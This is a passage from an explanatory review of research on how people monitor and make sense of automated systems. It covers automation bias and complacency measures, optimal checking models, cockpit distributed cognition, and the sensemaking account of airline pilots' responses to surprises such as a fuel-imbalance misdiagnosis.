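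*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a replication from 2025, found the same lack of connection in a different measure. It found no effect of trust on how well people took over from automated systems. Griffiths and colleagues had reported that people took longer to take over from highly automated systems when their trust was higher than usual. Among people who were already very trusting, each extra point on the trust scale added nearly ten seconds.

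Skitka's students are a partial exception. Those who thought that the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that errors fell in perfect step as the estimate rose.) But the students gave their estimates after the flights, and those who checked the gauges would have caught more of the wrong instructions. Careful checking may therefore have lowered their opinion of the aid, rather than a low opinion making them check more carefully.

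Trust may still affect monitoring. A person could check less as her own trust grows, even if the correlation between trust and checking is low across people. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust*, which set out to examine where people look as their trust changes, describes the findings on trust and attention as scarce. But researchers cannot use a trust questionnaire to identify who will stop monitoring.

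### Rare failures and realistic work

In laboratory experiments, automation usually fails often because researchers need enough failures to count. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour. In an aircraft, a serious failure of the same kind might not happen for years. People could become far less watchful over that time, so the experiments may underestimate complacency. But real pilots also have training, colleagues and a strong motive to avoid a crash, so the experiments may instead overestimate it. Thackray and Touchstone thought that settling this might take long field studies, with occasional failures introduced into real or highly realistic work.

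The results also seem to depend on who takes part. Many of the experiments used students, who often took part for course credit and had little to lose from mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem in newer research. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them tasks they had no stake or expertise in. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

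That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it can't explain away the results with pilots, air traffic controllers and mammogram readers. Automation can clearly lead competent people to miss things they would otherwise have noticed. It is much less certain how often this happens in ordinary work, or how often they should have been checking. A student whose aid is wrong every few minutes has good reason to check every instruction, but the right amount of checking is much less obvious for a pilot whose equipment fails once in several years.

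## When does infrequent checking count as a bias?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers measured complacency. Suppose someone has several jobs, including monitoring a machine that hardly ever fails. She should check it only occasionally, because every check takes time from her other jobs. If the machine fails between two checks, she will catch the failure late or miss it, even though she divided her time well. So a missed failure doesn't prove that she was complacent. To prove complacency, a researcher has to know how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often.

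Much of the laboratory evidence lacks that first number. Participants in Parasuraman's 1993 study noticed only a third of the failures of a steady automated routine, but that figure alone doesn't show how many an ideal participant would have noticed. Moray and Inagaki also thought the label was unfair. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they warn that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

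They wanted researchers to compare people with a normative model, which specifies how often an operator should ideally look. They called monitoring that matches the model "eutactic", meaning well judged. An operator who looks less often is complacent, and one who looks more often is too sceptical.

### The sampling theorem

Moray and Inagaki took their standard from engineering. Under the sampling theorem, someone has to measure a changing signal at least twice per cycle of its fastest part to be able to reconstruct it. A tide takes about twelve hours to go out and return, so a harbour master has to measure it at least every six hours. If she measured every twelve, she would find the water at about the same height each time and might conclude that the water level doesn't change.

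In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe how John Senders applied this to people in the 1960s. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. They looked more often at faster pointers, making about 2.4 more glances for each extra cycle, close to what the theorem requires. But when Senders gave five high-school students six dials, the increase was only 0.6 glances per cycle. Eisma and his colleagues repeated the six-dial study with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got almost the same result.

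It is hard to say whether these students looked often enough. In the layout that needed the least eye movement, they looked at the slowest dial about every 8 seconds, when the theorem required a look every 17. They looked at the fastest dial about every 1.8 seconds, when it required nearly one look a second. By that standard, they were too sceptical about the slowest dial and complacent about the fastest. However, another version of the theorem requires only half as many looks from someone who can also see how fast a pointer is moving, and by that version they looked often enough at both.

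The students also varied the timing of their looks. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the mark as when it was 45 degrees away. That was sensible, because they only had to notice when the pointer crossed the mark, not reconstruct its whole movement.

Real work fits the theorem even less well. A refrigeration unit that runs perfectly for a thousand hours and then stops has no cycle to measure. The theorem also ignores how much harm a missed change could do, so it requires checking a dial that hardly matters as often as one where an oversight could kill somebody.

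### What a look costs and what it is worth

Later models included these factors. Eisma and colleagues describe Jaime Carbonell's model, in which looking at one instrument means putting off the others. The longer an instrument goes unwatched, the more likely it is to have passed its limit. The best policy is to look next at the instrument for which that chance, combined with the harm from missing the change, is greatest.

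Christopher Wickens and colleagues built a model of where people look, based on four influences: how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look at, how often it is likely to change, and how much it matters. Many experiments have supported it. But people don't always look where they should. For example, a flashing light attracts the eye even if it is unimportant.

An invented example shows how a cost-based standard works. A packer at a flower wholesaler works beside a cold store with an automatic temperature controller. Glancing at the thermometer takes her two seconds, so at £18 an hour each check costs c = £0.01. The controller fails on average once in 1,000 hours, a rate of r = 0.001 per hour. Until someone notices a failure, flowers spoil at a rate of L = £500 an hour.

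If the packer checks every T hours, her checks cost c/T per hour. A failure can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and costs LT/2. Failures arrive at rate r, which makes the expected loss rLT/2 per hour. The total is therefore

c/T + rLT/2.

Checking less often makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when T = √(2c/(rL)). With these numbers, T is √0.04, or 0.2 hours, so the packer should check every 12 minutes.

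Now suppose a psychologist secretly breaks the controller at a random moment and counts the failure as detected if the packer notices within 3 minutes. The packer will detect only a quarter of such failures, because her next check is more than 3 minutes away for 9 minutes out of every 12. Checking every 3 minutes would raise her score to 100% but cost the business about 21p an hour in glances and spoiled flowers, compared with 10p at the optimal interval of 12 minutes.

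If the wholesaler buys a controller that fails ten times less often, the best interval rises to about 38 minutes. The packer's score on the same test falls to about 8%, although she is still checking as often as she should. A detection score can therefore make people look more complacent because their equipment has improved.

The formula is also relevant to the finding that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once. A busy packer loses more work each time she looks away to check. If she loses four times as much, she should check half as often, every 24 minutes. The pharmacist who stops opening the laboratory page on a busy Friday may be doing so for the same reason, so some of the behavior that counts as complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's model may be a reasonable response to having more to do.

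Complacency is still possible. A packer who looked every two hours would cost the business about 50p an hour, five times the minimum. But smaller departures from the ideal are hard to criticise, because checking twice as often or half as often adds only 2.5p an hour.

The answer also depends heavily on L, which is much harder to agree on when the loss is an airliner than when it is a room of flowers. If L were 100 times larger, the packer should look every 72 seconds. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, distinguishes people who don't perceive a risk from people who perceive it and accept it. The first group have r or L wrong, while the second may put a lower value on the loss than their critics do.

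### Do people fall short of the optimum?

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied this approach to earlier complacency data in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the others, which seems to support the complacency account. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson argued that complacency should not produce that pattern.

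In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the flower example it changes with the failure rate. The best strategy evidently depends on how a researcher sets the payoffs. Improvement over time doesn't rule out bias, since people can get better and still check too rarely.

Another approach is to judge the person and the machine together. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo with automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People with the more reliable automation noticed fewer of its misses. But out of 1,000 faults, the most reliable system would leave only 3 for the person to find, and the least reliable would leave 130. Someone who missed all 3 would still end up with fewer undetected faults than someone who found 120 of the 130.

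In 2007, Wickens and Dixon analyzed 22 studies and found that people and automation together did better as the automation became more reliable, even if the people missed more. When reliability fell below about 70%, the combination did worse than a person with no automation.

Onnasch and colleagues then gave students in a flight simulation alarms that caught about 69% to 94% of engine problems. Every group with an alarm did better at detecting these problems than a group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm had to compensate by giving the gauges more attention, which left less for another task, and they did relatively worse on it.

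People can also fall short of an optimum by using automation too little. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared how well people performed with an automated adviser with the best that the person and the adviser could have achieved together. The advice helped, but people remained far below that level, whatever form the advice took. Someone who ignores good advice would also fall short, so the gap doesn't show that people were complacent.

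Whether infrequent checking counts as a bias also depends on whose optimum it is compared with. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) models a driver who does as well as possible within the limits of human attention and of what she can see. By that standard, a driver who glances at a screen and briefly loses track of the road may still be dividing her attention as well as anyone could.

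### The space-capsule experiments

Bahner, Manzey and colleagues set a standard for checking without having to put a number on the burden of each check. They used the life-support simulation, AutoCAMS. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could record which readings the student had opened.

The researchers worked out in advance which steps were needed to check each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, others needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two actions, in which the student changed something in the system to rule out another possible fault. A student who sent a repair order without taking all these steps had checked too little. This standard was the researchers' version of Moray and Inagaki's normative model, so they no longer had to infer complacency from a missed failure.

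In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked everything they needed to. In a later experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the next one wrong. Eighteen students, or 43%, followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault wasn't especially difficult to diagnose.

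The students looked less complacent in the records of what they opened than in their error rate. When the aid was working properly, they took about 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this didn't fall during the session. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues called this an optimisation, because it saved effort without weakening the check. If they had counted every useful reading, the same students would have appeared steadily more complacent.

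### Is checking everything the right standard?

The AutoCAMS standard lists what a student needs to know to be certain of a diagnosis, but certainty may not be worth the time. The students had other work, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appeared. While they checked, the fault remained and the oxygen level could drift.

A rough calculation suggests that, if time was all that mattered, students in the simulation would have done better to accept every diagnosis and correct the occasional mistake than to check each one fully. A repair took a minute, and if it was the wrong one, the warning light stayed red and the student had to find the right one. With an aid that is wrong once in 19 faults, checking every diagnosis would save only about three seconds per fault on average. Students with the aid took between 21 and 29 seconds to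 order the correct repair, and presumably spent much of that time checking.

On a real spacecraft, an extra minute with faulty life support could be far more serious, and full checking would easily be worth half a minute. The students had also received an explicit warning to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so those who didn't were disobeying an instruction. Disobedience matters in a workplace, but it is a different failing from misjudging how much checking a machine needs.

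The students could have skipped steps because they were weighing effort against benefit or because they were complacent. They took 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid mainly left out the extra actions, which were the most laborious part. This looks like weighing effort, but complacent students would probably drop the laborious steps first too.

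Training people with failures improved their checking, but this too may have been because it corrected a belief about the aid, not because it reduced a bias. Manzey and colleagues had told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, so the students had to guess how often it would fail. A student who saw it fail on the first fault had good reason to raise her guess.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the students kept checking almost everything even after their trust had largely recovered. If they had been revising their estimate of the failure rate, they should have started checking a little less. The early failure may instead have given them a habit of checking, which is useful if an employer wants thorough checks, whether or not those checks are worth the effort.

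### Looking without seeing

The time that checking takes is a much weaker excuse for the students who opened everything they needed to check the diagnosis and still followed it when it was wrong, because they had already spent that time. Across the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported together, 16 of the 29 students who made the error had done this.

In the first experiment, timing gave evidence that the students who missed the wrong diagnosis had looked at the readings without taking them in. They spent no longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer, presumably because something didn't fit.

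In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Five students had opened everything and still accepted the diagnosis, and four of them could not report the readings correctly. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling all the readings they had checked.

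Four people is a very small sample, but three of them made the same mistake. They said that the flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much too low, and a normal flow is what they should have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have taken in almost nothing and filled the gap from the diagnosis, either as they looked or when the researchers asked. Or they may have read the number after the diagnosis had already persuaded them what it would be. Moray and Inagaki's standard could not have identified these students, because it counts how often people look and they had looked at everything.

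## How does the distributed sensemaking account explain a breakdown?

Some students in the life-support experiments remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis had led them to expect. In the automation-bias account, they had looked without paying enough attention. Sensemaking researchers put more weight on the expectation. They think expectations guide what everyone looks for and notices, including people who get the answer right. To explain a breakdown, they therefore study the instruments, procedures and colleagues that helped create the expectation, as well as the person who had it.

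### How a cockpit remembers

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes a routine job that airline crews do before landing. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so to fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats from the front of the wings and flaps from the back, in stages. If the aircraft slows too much before the crew does this, the wings may stall. If the crew does it too early, the fast air strains the flaps and slats. The pilots therefore need to know the right speed for each stage, which depends on how heavy the aircraft is that day.

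In the MD-80, the airliner in Hutchins's example, the pilots don't have to memorise these speeds. About half an hour before landing, when the crew is not very busy, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the matching page in a booklet of cards. The card for 122,000 pounds lists 227 knots as the slowest safe speed with nothing extended, and 128 knots for landing with full flaps. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers called speed bugs to the main speeds on the rim of his own airspeed dial.

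During the approach, the pilot who is flying watches the needle move towards a marker and calls for the next flap setting. He no longer has to recall the number or even read it. Another marker shows the target speed, and its base covers about ten knots of the dial, so if the needle points to any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of its target. Pilots found this use for themselves. The engineer who specified a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specification did not give the width of the base.

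Hutchins concluded that speed bugs are part of how the whole cockpit remembers, rather than an improvement to a pilot's own memory. This illustrates distributed cognition, the view that people, instruments and procedures together do the remembering, noticing and deciding. Hollan and Hutchins argue more generally that things are parts of the same cognitive process because of how they work together, and that they need not all be in one brain.

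The idea that a cockpit remembers is useful even to someone who takes it as a metaphor, because a researcher can see the card and the markers, whereas she has to guess at what is in a pilot's head. She can also work out how a mistake would spread. Suppose the pilot picks the wrong card. Both pilots set their markers to the same wrong speeds, so their dials match when they compare them before landing. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the display. This is easy, since crews normally put the card a few inches below that display, but it's a different check from the one on the checklist.

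Hutchins described a process that works. In more than 100 flights he observed, he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his analysis falls short of describing the crew and aircraft as a joint system. One limitation is that an autopilot can change mode without a command, unlike a speed bug, which stays where the pilot puts it.

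In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods analyse people and technology by what they achieve together. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* explains that, in this tradition, a cognitive system is one that can control what it does, changing its behaviour based on experience. Most living things and some machines meet this definition. A crew and its autopilot form a joint cognitive system because they control the flight together.

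A person and an automated system can together lose control of a situation even if each follows its own rules correctly. For example, a pilot might enter a number as an angle of descent when the autopilot is in a mode that treats the number as a rate. The autopilot then flies the rate it was given, and the aircraft descends much faster than the pilot intended. An engineer who tested the autopilot alone would find nothing wrong with it.

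### Fitting events into a frame

The idea of sensemaking came from the study of organisations. Karl Weick, who introduced it, repeats an earlier definition in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020): "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". The images are "plausible" because people in the middle of events rarely have time to establish the truth, so they settle for a story that is good enough to act on. Their development is "retrospective" because people work the story out from what has already happened, including what they have done.

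Weick describes sensemaking as a cycle in which people turn a confusing stream of events into a hunch, put the hunch into words and act on it. Their action then changes the events, whereas the clues in a puzzle stay the same while you think. A pilot who acts on a wrong hunch can create new evidence or lose the evidence she needed to correct it.

One of Weick's examples is Scott Snook's analysis of an incident over Iraq in April 1994, when two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters and killed 26 people. Snook came to think it was more important to ask what the pilots believed they were seeing than why they decided to fire. He realised that he might have made the same mistake, and suggested thinking of such people as "good people struggling to make sense". This is a humane way to start an investigation, but it doesn't explain why the pilots misunderstood what they saw.

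Sieck, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues (2007) tried to describe that process with the data/frame model, which they set out in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army. A frame is a person's current understanding of a situation, which guides what she expects, looks for and does. It might be a story, a map or a script. People usually start a frame from one or two striking facts, called anchors, and the frame then affects which other facts they notice. For instance, a farmer and a sailor watching the same clouds will look for different things.

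Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts of people getting lost while driving, a situation that illustrates the model well. A driver might think, for example, that she is leaving a town by the north road. She expects to pass a church, sees one, and adds it to her picture of where she is, which is called elaborating the frame. Then a river that should be on her right appears on her left, and she begins to question the frame.

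She may preserve the frame by deciding that the road must have crossed the river while she was talking. Or she may compare frames by considering whether she took the wrong exit from the roundabout or missed a turning later, which a road sign would settle. If neither idea fits, she must seek a new frame, probably by stopping to look for landmarks. Eventually she realises that she left by the south road. This is re-framing, and it changes the meaning of what she has already seen, because the church that reassured her was a different one from the church she expected.

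Preserving a frame is often sensible, because most odd readings turn out to be trivial and a driver who gave up her route at every surprise would struggle to reach her destination. But the model doesn't specify how much contrary evidence should make someone give up a frame, so it can describe a mistake more easily than it can predict one. Sieck and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed to specify the activities more precisely.

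They also compared experts with novices in information operations, military work that includes influencing local opinion. Both groups made sense of events in much the same way, but the experts knew more and so could make more connections. In one exercise, participants read about Serb students in Kosovo who travelled to college on a bus with a military escort. When the army withdrew the armoured vehicles, ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. Among participants with field experience, 23% asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices.

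The real reason was that the students' mothers would not let them go. Only three participants suggested that families might be making the decision, and participants with field experience were no more likely to do so. Experience seems to have helped people ask a useful question but not answer it. It also tended to make them more confident, so it may not reliably stop people from holding on to a wrong frame.

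Attfield, Fields and Baber point out in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* that the data/frame model can easily be read as a theory about one person's thoughts. They describe a military exercise in which an analyst had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages. The analyst had printed tables of radio types and call signs and crossed out those that did not match a message, so part of the frame was on paper. The analyst's conclusions also went back to the people intercepting the messages and affected what they listened for next.

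A cockpit checklist can work in a similar way. The people who wrote it decided long before the flight how to handle a fault, so a crew that uses the checklist also adopts their understanding of the fault. This saves a great deal of time if the crew has the right checklist.

### Two pilots and an aircraft

*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) combines these ideas in a crew–aircraft model, using interviews with airline pilots. The model has a loop for each pilot and another for the aircraft. In a pilot's loop, events shape the frame, the frame guides action, and the action leads to new events. For example, a pilot might see that the aircraft is too high on its descent, decide that a tailwind is the cause, and raise the wing panels that help the aircraft descend. The aircraft then sinks faster, which supports her explanation.

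Rankin and colleagues added an outer loop for expectations. While a pilot acts, she also imagines what will happen next, which pilots call "staying ahead of the aircraft". She might expect to be back on the planned path in two minutes, so she knows when to look at the altimeter and what it should show. If it shows something else, she has a reason to question her frame. But expectations can also make a problem harder to see if the wrong explanation leads to the same expectation as the right one.

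The aircraft's own loop continues whether or not the pilots are following it. Its systems respond to their sensors, the weather disturbs the flight, and the results reach the pilots as new events. Meanwhile, one pilot is flying and the other is monitoring, so they may expect different things. They can correct each other's frames by talking, but one pilot can also pass on a mistake to the other.

A breakdown can start with a cue that is too faint. One crew abandoned a landing and believed the autopilot was flying the aircraft away from the runway, when it had switched off. The nose rose as they expected because the autopilot had earlier adjusted the aircraft to pitch up. What they felt and saw was consistent with the autopilot being either on or off, so they had little reason to question their belief that it was on.

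In other cases, the cues are obvious but contradict each other, which was the most common difficulty the pilots reported. A crew might hear a warning that the airspeed sensors disagree, then find that all the dials show the same speed. If no explanation fits, the pilots can stop looking for one, turn off the automation and fly by hand. Rankin and colleagues added this to Klein's list of activities as "abandoning the search for a frame". The pilots still don't know what is wrong, but they have returned to a situation they know how to control. Doing this isn't always the best choice, because flying by hand adds work and a hasty response can make things worse.

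Sometimes the pilots understand the problem but have too little time. A frame includes a plan for the next few actions, so a pilot who is about to land and accidentally presses the button for climbing away has to replace the whole plan in seconds. Rankin and colleagues call this rapid frame-switching. Meanwhile, the aircraft is climbing and gaining speed, so what the pilot sees changes as he tries to understand it.

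Weak feedback is particularly dangerous when the automation acts without a command. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe automation that cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real world. It may cause an accident by doing what would be right if the model were accurate. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a system called MCAS responded to bad sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots could feel the aircraft moving, but the cockpit did not clearly show which system was responsible.

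Before the first of those crashes, the pilots' manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS, so the crew could hardly consider an explanation that involved it. This is an extreme case of a common problem, because no pilot fully understands every system in a modern airliner. Sieck and colleagues found that even experts piece together fragments of knowledge as they need them, such as which causes usually produce which effects. That generally works, but it can fail when several systems affect one another in an unfamiliar way.

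The sensemaking account includes such gaps in knowledge, which Parasuraman and Manzey left out of their integrated model. It therefore covers more accidents, but its wider scope also makes it harder to prove wrong.

### A faulty valve and a healthy engine

An interview reported by Rankin and colleagues gives a clear example. An airliner was cruising when the captain left the cockpit to use the toilet. While he was away, a warning appeared that the fuel was out of balance. The first officer checked the wing tanks and found that one held 600 kg less than the other. He decided there was a fuel leak and took out the checklist for it.

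When the captain came back, the first officer told him about the problem, and both became convinced that fuel was leaking. They continued through the checklist, looking for evidence of a leak, and as a result shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, part of the plumbing that lets an engine use fuel from the tank on the other side. One tank was low, but the other still contained as much fuel as before take-off.

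Some invented numbers show why the full tank mattered. Suppose each tank started with 4,000 kg and each engine has burned 300 kg. If another 600 kg had leaked from the left side, the left tank would hold 3,100 kg and the right tank 3,700 kg. If instead a faulty valve had made both engines draw from the left tank, the left would hold 3,400 kg and the right 4,000 kg. The difference is 600 kg either way, so a crew could not use it alone to tell a leak from a faulty valve. If they noticed that the right tank was still full, they would know that its fuel was not reaching an engine.

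In the data/frame model, the imbalance was the anchor. A leak explained it, and people tend to stop looking for other explanations once they have a plausible one. The first officer then had a reason to look for signs of a leak, and the low tank was one. The full tank would have seemed reassuring or irrelevant unless he was already wondering where the engines were getting their fuel.

The captain's return could have broken this chain, because he had not yet formed an opinion. But Rankin and colleagues suggest that the first officer made it harder for the captain to think of alternatives by presenting the problem as a leak. If the first officer had said only that the tanks differed by 600 kg, the captain would have had to find an explanation himself. He might still have decided on a leak, but he would have reached that opinion independently.

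The checklist included steps to rule out other causes of an imbalance, so it gave the crew a chance to discover their mistake. But they were using it to deal with a leak they already believed they had. Another pilot in the interviews complained that checklists and procedures "encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem". Each completed step probably made the leak seem more certain, although completing a step is not evidence of a leak.

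Shutting down the engine then made the mistake harder to find. Rankin and colleagues report that, because of the shutdown, the crew never noticed that the other tank was still at its original level. The danger in Weick's cycle is that acting on a mistaken explanation can also create new problems, as it did here by leaving the crew with an engine out, which was serious in itself.

The first officer failed to read a gauge properly, and a more careful reading might have saved the engine. But this doesn't explain why the error survived the captain's return and a checklist with steps meant to catch it. On the sensemaking account, the first officer's expectation made the wrong explanation attractive, the captain picked it up from their conversation, and following the procedure led them both towards the shutdown. A change at any of these points might have prevented the shutdown. For example, the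 fuel display could show how much each tank has supplied since take-off, or pilots could practise looking for what Rankin and colleagues call "frame-breakers", the cues that would show a likely explanation to be wrong.

The automation correctly warned of an imbalance, but a person misdiagnosed it, so this was not a commission error. It is difficult to blame the crew's trust in the machine.

Still, the case is a useful illustration of the account but a weak test of it. The pilot described the events from memory after he knew about the valve, and Rankin and colleagues treat all such stories as approximate. The case also lacks a comparison with crews who had the same warning and checklist and found the faulty valve, so it can't show how much of the mistake was due to the situation and how much to this crew.

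### The process and the result

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness can also describe the first officer's mistake. He correctly perceived the difference between the tanks but misunderstood what it meant, so he made a wrong prediction about the flight. He also failed to perceive, or at least to take in, that one tank was full. This clearly describes what he did and didn't know at that moment, but not how he came to believe in the leak, which is what a sensemaking researcher wants to explain.

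In a 1995 passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, Endsley defined situation awareness as "a state of knowledge" and called the process of reaching it situation assessment. So she and the sensemaking researchers agree that the process and the result are different. They disagree more about which deserves attention, and about what it means to say that a pilot "lost situation awareness".

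Rankin and colleagues dislike that phrase because it suggests that the pilot was inattentive, when she may have been paying close attention to the wrong things for reasons that made sense to her. Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that her critics have misunderstood her model, and her 1995 definition does leave room for the process they want to study. But the critics also object to how people use the term in practice. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Weber and others in which flight examiners rated pilots' skills inconsistently, particularly their situation awareness, perhaps because the examiners found it hard to judge what was in a pilot's head.

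The two ideas are also studied differently. To measure situation awareness, a researcher can pause a simulated flight and ask the pilots what is happening, which gives her a score to compare across crews. To study sensemaking, she has to follow what the pilots expected, where they looked and what they told each other, which takes much longer and is harder to score. If someone had paused the flight with the fuel imbalance just after the captain sat down, both pilots would have said there was a leak. Their answers would have shown that both were wrong, but not that one had got the idea from the other.

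## What have studies of pilots shown about making sense of surprises?

Rankin and colleagues heard the fuel-leak story in interviews with 20 airline pilots, held at the start of a European research project on how crews stay in control of highly automated aircraft. The pilots were volunteers, and most were very experienced. Fourteen were instructors or examiners, and the group averaged 49 years of age and almost 11,000 flight hours.

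The researchers interviewed each pilot for 50 to 90 minutes about recent situations that had surprised them, whether or not the flight had been in danger. They labelled each of the 48 resulting cases with activities from the data/frame model, such as questioning or preserving a frame, and then compared the cases to see what had helped or hindered re-framing.

They sorted the difficulties into nine kinds. Five are about understanding what is happening: cues that are too faint, problems that build up unnoticed, conflicting information, getting stuck on one explanation, and knowing too little about a system. The other four are sudden changes, competing goals, having to decide while still uncertain, and trouble with roles and communication.

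For example, one crew heard a warning that they had left the correct descent path, although every instrument showed them exactly on it. The airport had reported a slightly wrong air pressure, which the flight computer used to calculate the path. The airline allowed this kind of approach only in daylight and good visibility, so the crew could look outside, see that the warning was false and carry on.

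In another case, three pilots on a long flight swapped seats as they took turns resting. When they hit turbulence, the captain told the first officer to reduce speed. But the captain was flying at the time, so reducing speed was his own job. He had slipped back into his usual role of managing the flight.

No machine misled anybody in that second case, and many of the other surprises came from unexpected weather or late instructions from air traffic control. So the interviews are evidence about surprise in general, and only some of the cases are relevant to how people and automation fail together.

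### A warning that made no sense

The case of the airspeed warning that the dials contradicted does involve automation. The warning sounded early in the morning, during the descent at the end of a long flight. The captain compared both main airspeed indicators and the standby one and found no difference, so he had no reason to switch to another sensor. The crew first thought the warning system had malfunctioned.

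Then a message appeared that the wind-shear warning had failed. The autothrottle increased power, and the aircraft began to climb when it should have been descending. By then the captain had spent three or four minutes looking for an explanation. No checklist fitted, and he later told the interviewers that "there was no common sense in the whole system". He switched off the autothrottle and autopilot and flew by hand.

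Flying by hand stopped the climb, but the altitude on the instrument panel went blank when the captain disconnected the automation. Neither pilot could remember what altitude they had permission to descend to, because crews normally leave that to the system. In Hutchins's terms, the cockpit had lost part of its memory. The crew had to ask air traffic control for it again and write the answer down. They felt lucky that the weather was good.

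A complacency researcher might say that the captain took over too late, since he left the automation flying for minutes after the first warning and stepped in only when the aircraft went the wrong way. Rankin and colleagues describe this period as a search for a frame. The captain's account fits both descriptions, but it rules out the simplest complacency explanation, that he wasn't checking. He checked every airspeed indicator he had, and checking them confused him.

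### What a pilot can tell an interviewer

Rankin and colleagues chose interviews because simulator recordings can't show what a rare event on a real flight was like for the pilot. In one case, a captain who was new to his aircraft type pressed the go-around button by mistake, and the aircraft pitched up and gained 600 to 700 feet before he regained control. A count of errors would include the wrong button and perhaps a slow recovery, but not what the captain experienced.

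The other pilot's account explains more of the delay. He was an experienced captain supervising the new one, and he had to switch from the "picture" of an automatic approach to that of a manual climb. He was also wondering whether to take over. Part of the delay was deliberate, because he decided to say only that the new captain had hit the go-around button and then see how he reacted.

But pilots may misremember events or worry about how they come across. Rankin and colleagues therefore use the stories mainly to form hypotheses and draw no quantitative conclusions. They report that conflicting information was the most common difficulty, but this applies only to the stories these 20 pilots chose to tell.

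Like the fuel-leak case, the full set of interviews lacks a comparison group. Even if most of the crews who misunderstood a fault had settled on an explanation early, this would prove little, because crews who understood their faults may have settled just as early and happened to be right. Pilots have less reason to remember those flights, since nothing surprised them.

It is hard to think of an answer a pilot could have given in these interviews that would have counted against the sensemaking account. Under that account, a pilot who ignored a warning was preserving his frame, one who investigated it was questioning his frame, and one who gave up had abandoned the search. When two kinds of response did not fit the original data/frame model, the researchers added them to it. This is a reasonable way to develop a description, but it means the 48 cases illustrate the model rather than confirm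 it.

### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment that compared what pilots do when they expect an event with what they do when they don't. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published the experiment in 2013. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, they tested 18 pilots on three events: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

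The pilots recognised the events quickly and responded correctly when they came up as they do in training, but they responded more slowly and made more mistakes in the procedures when similar events came unexpectedly. Ignorance of the procedures probably doesn't explain the difference, because the pilots clearly knew them. The result suggests that airline training partly teaches pilots to respond to events they already know are coming.

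According to the review, the pilots may have been startled as well as surprised. Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening, and a loud bang can startle you even if you expect it. Casner and his colleagues also did not report checking how surprised their pilots were.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) trained 20 airline pilots to recover from stalls in a simulator, then gave each pilot the same stall twice. Before one stall, the researchers told the pilot it was coming. Before the other, they said the stall exercises were over and the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

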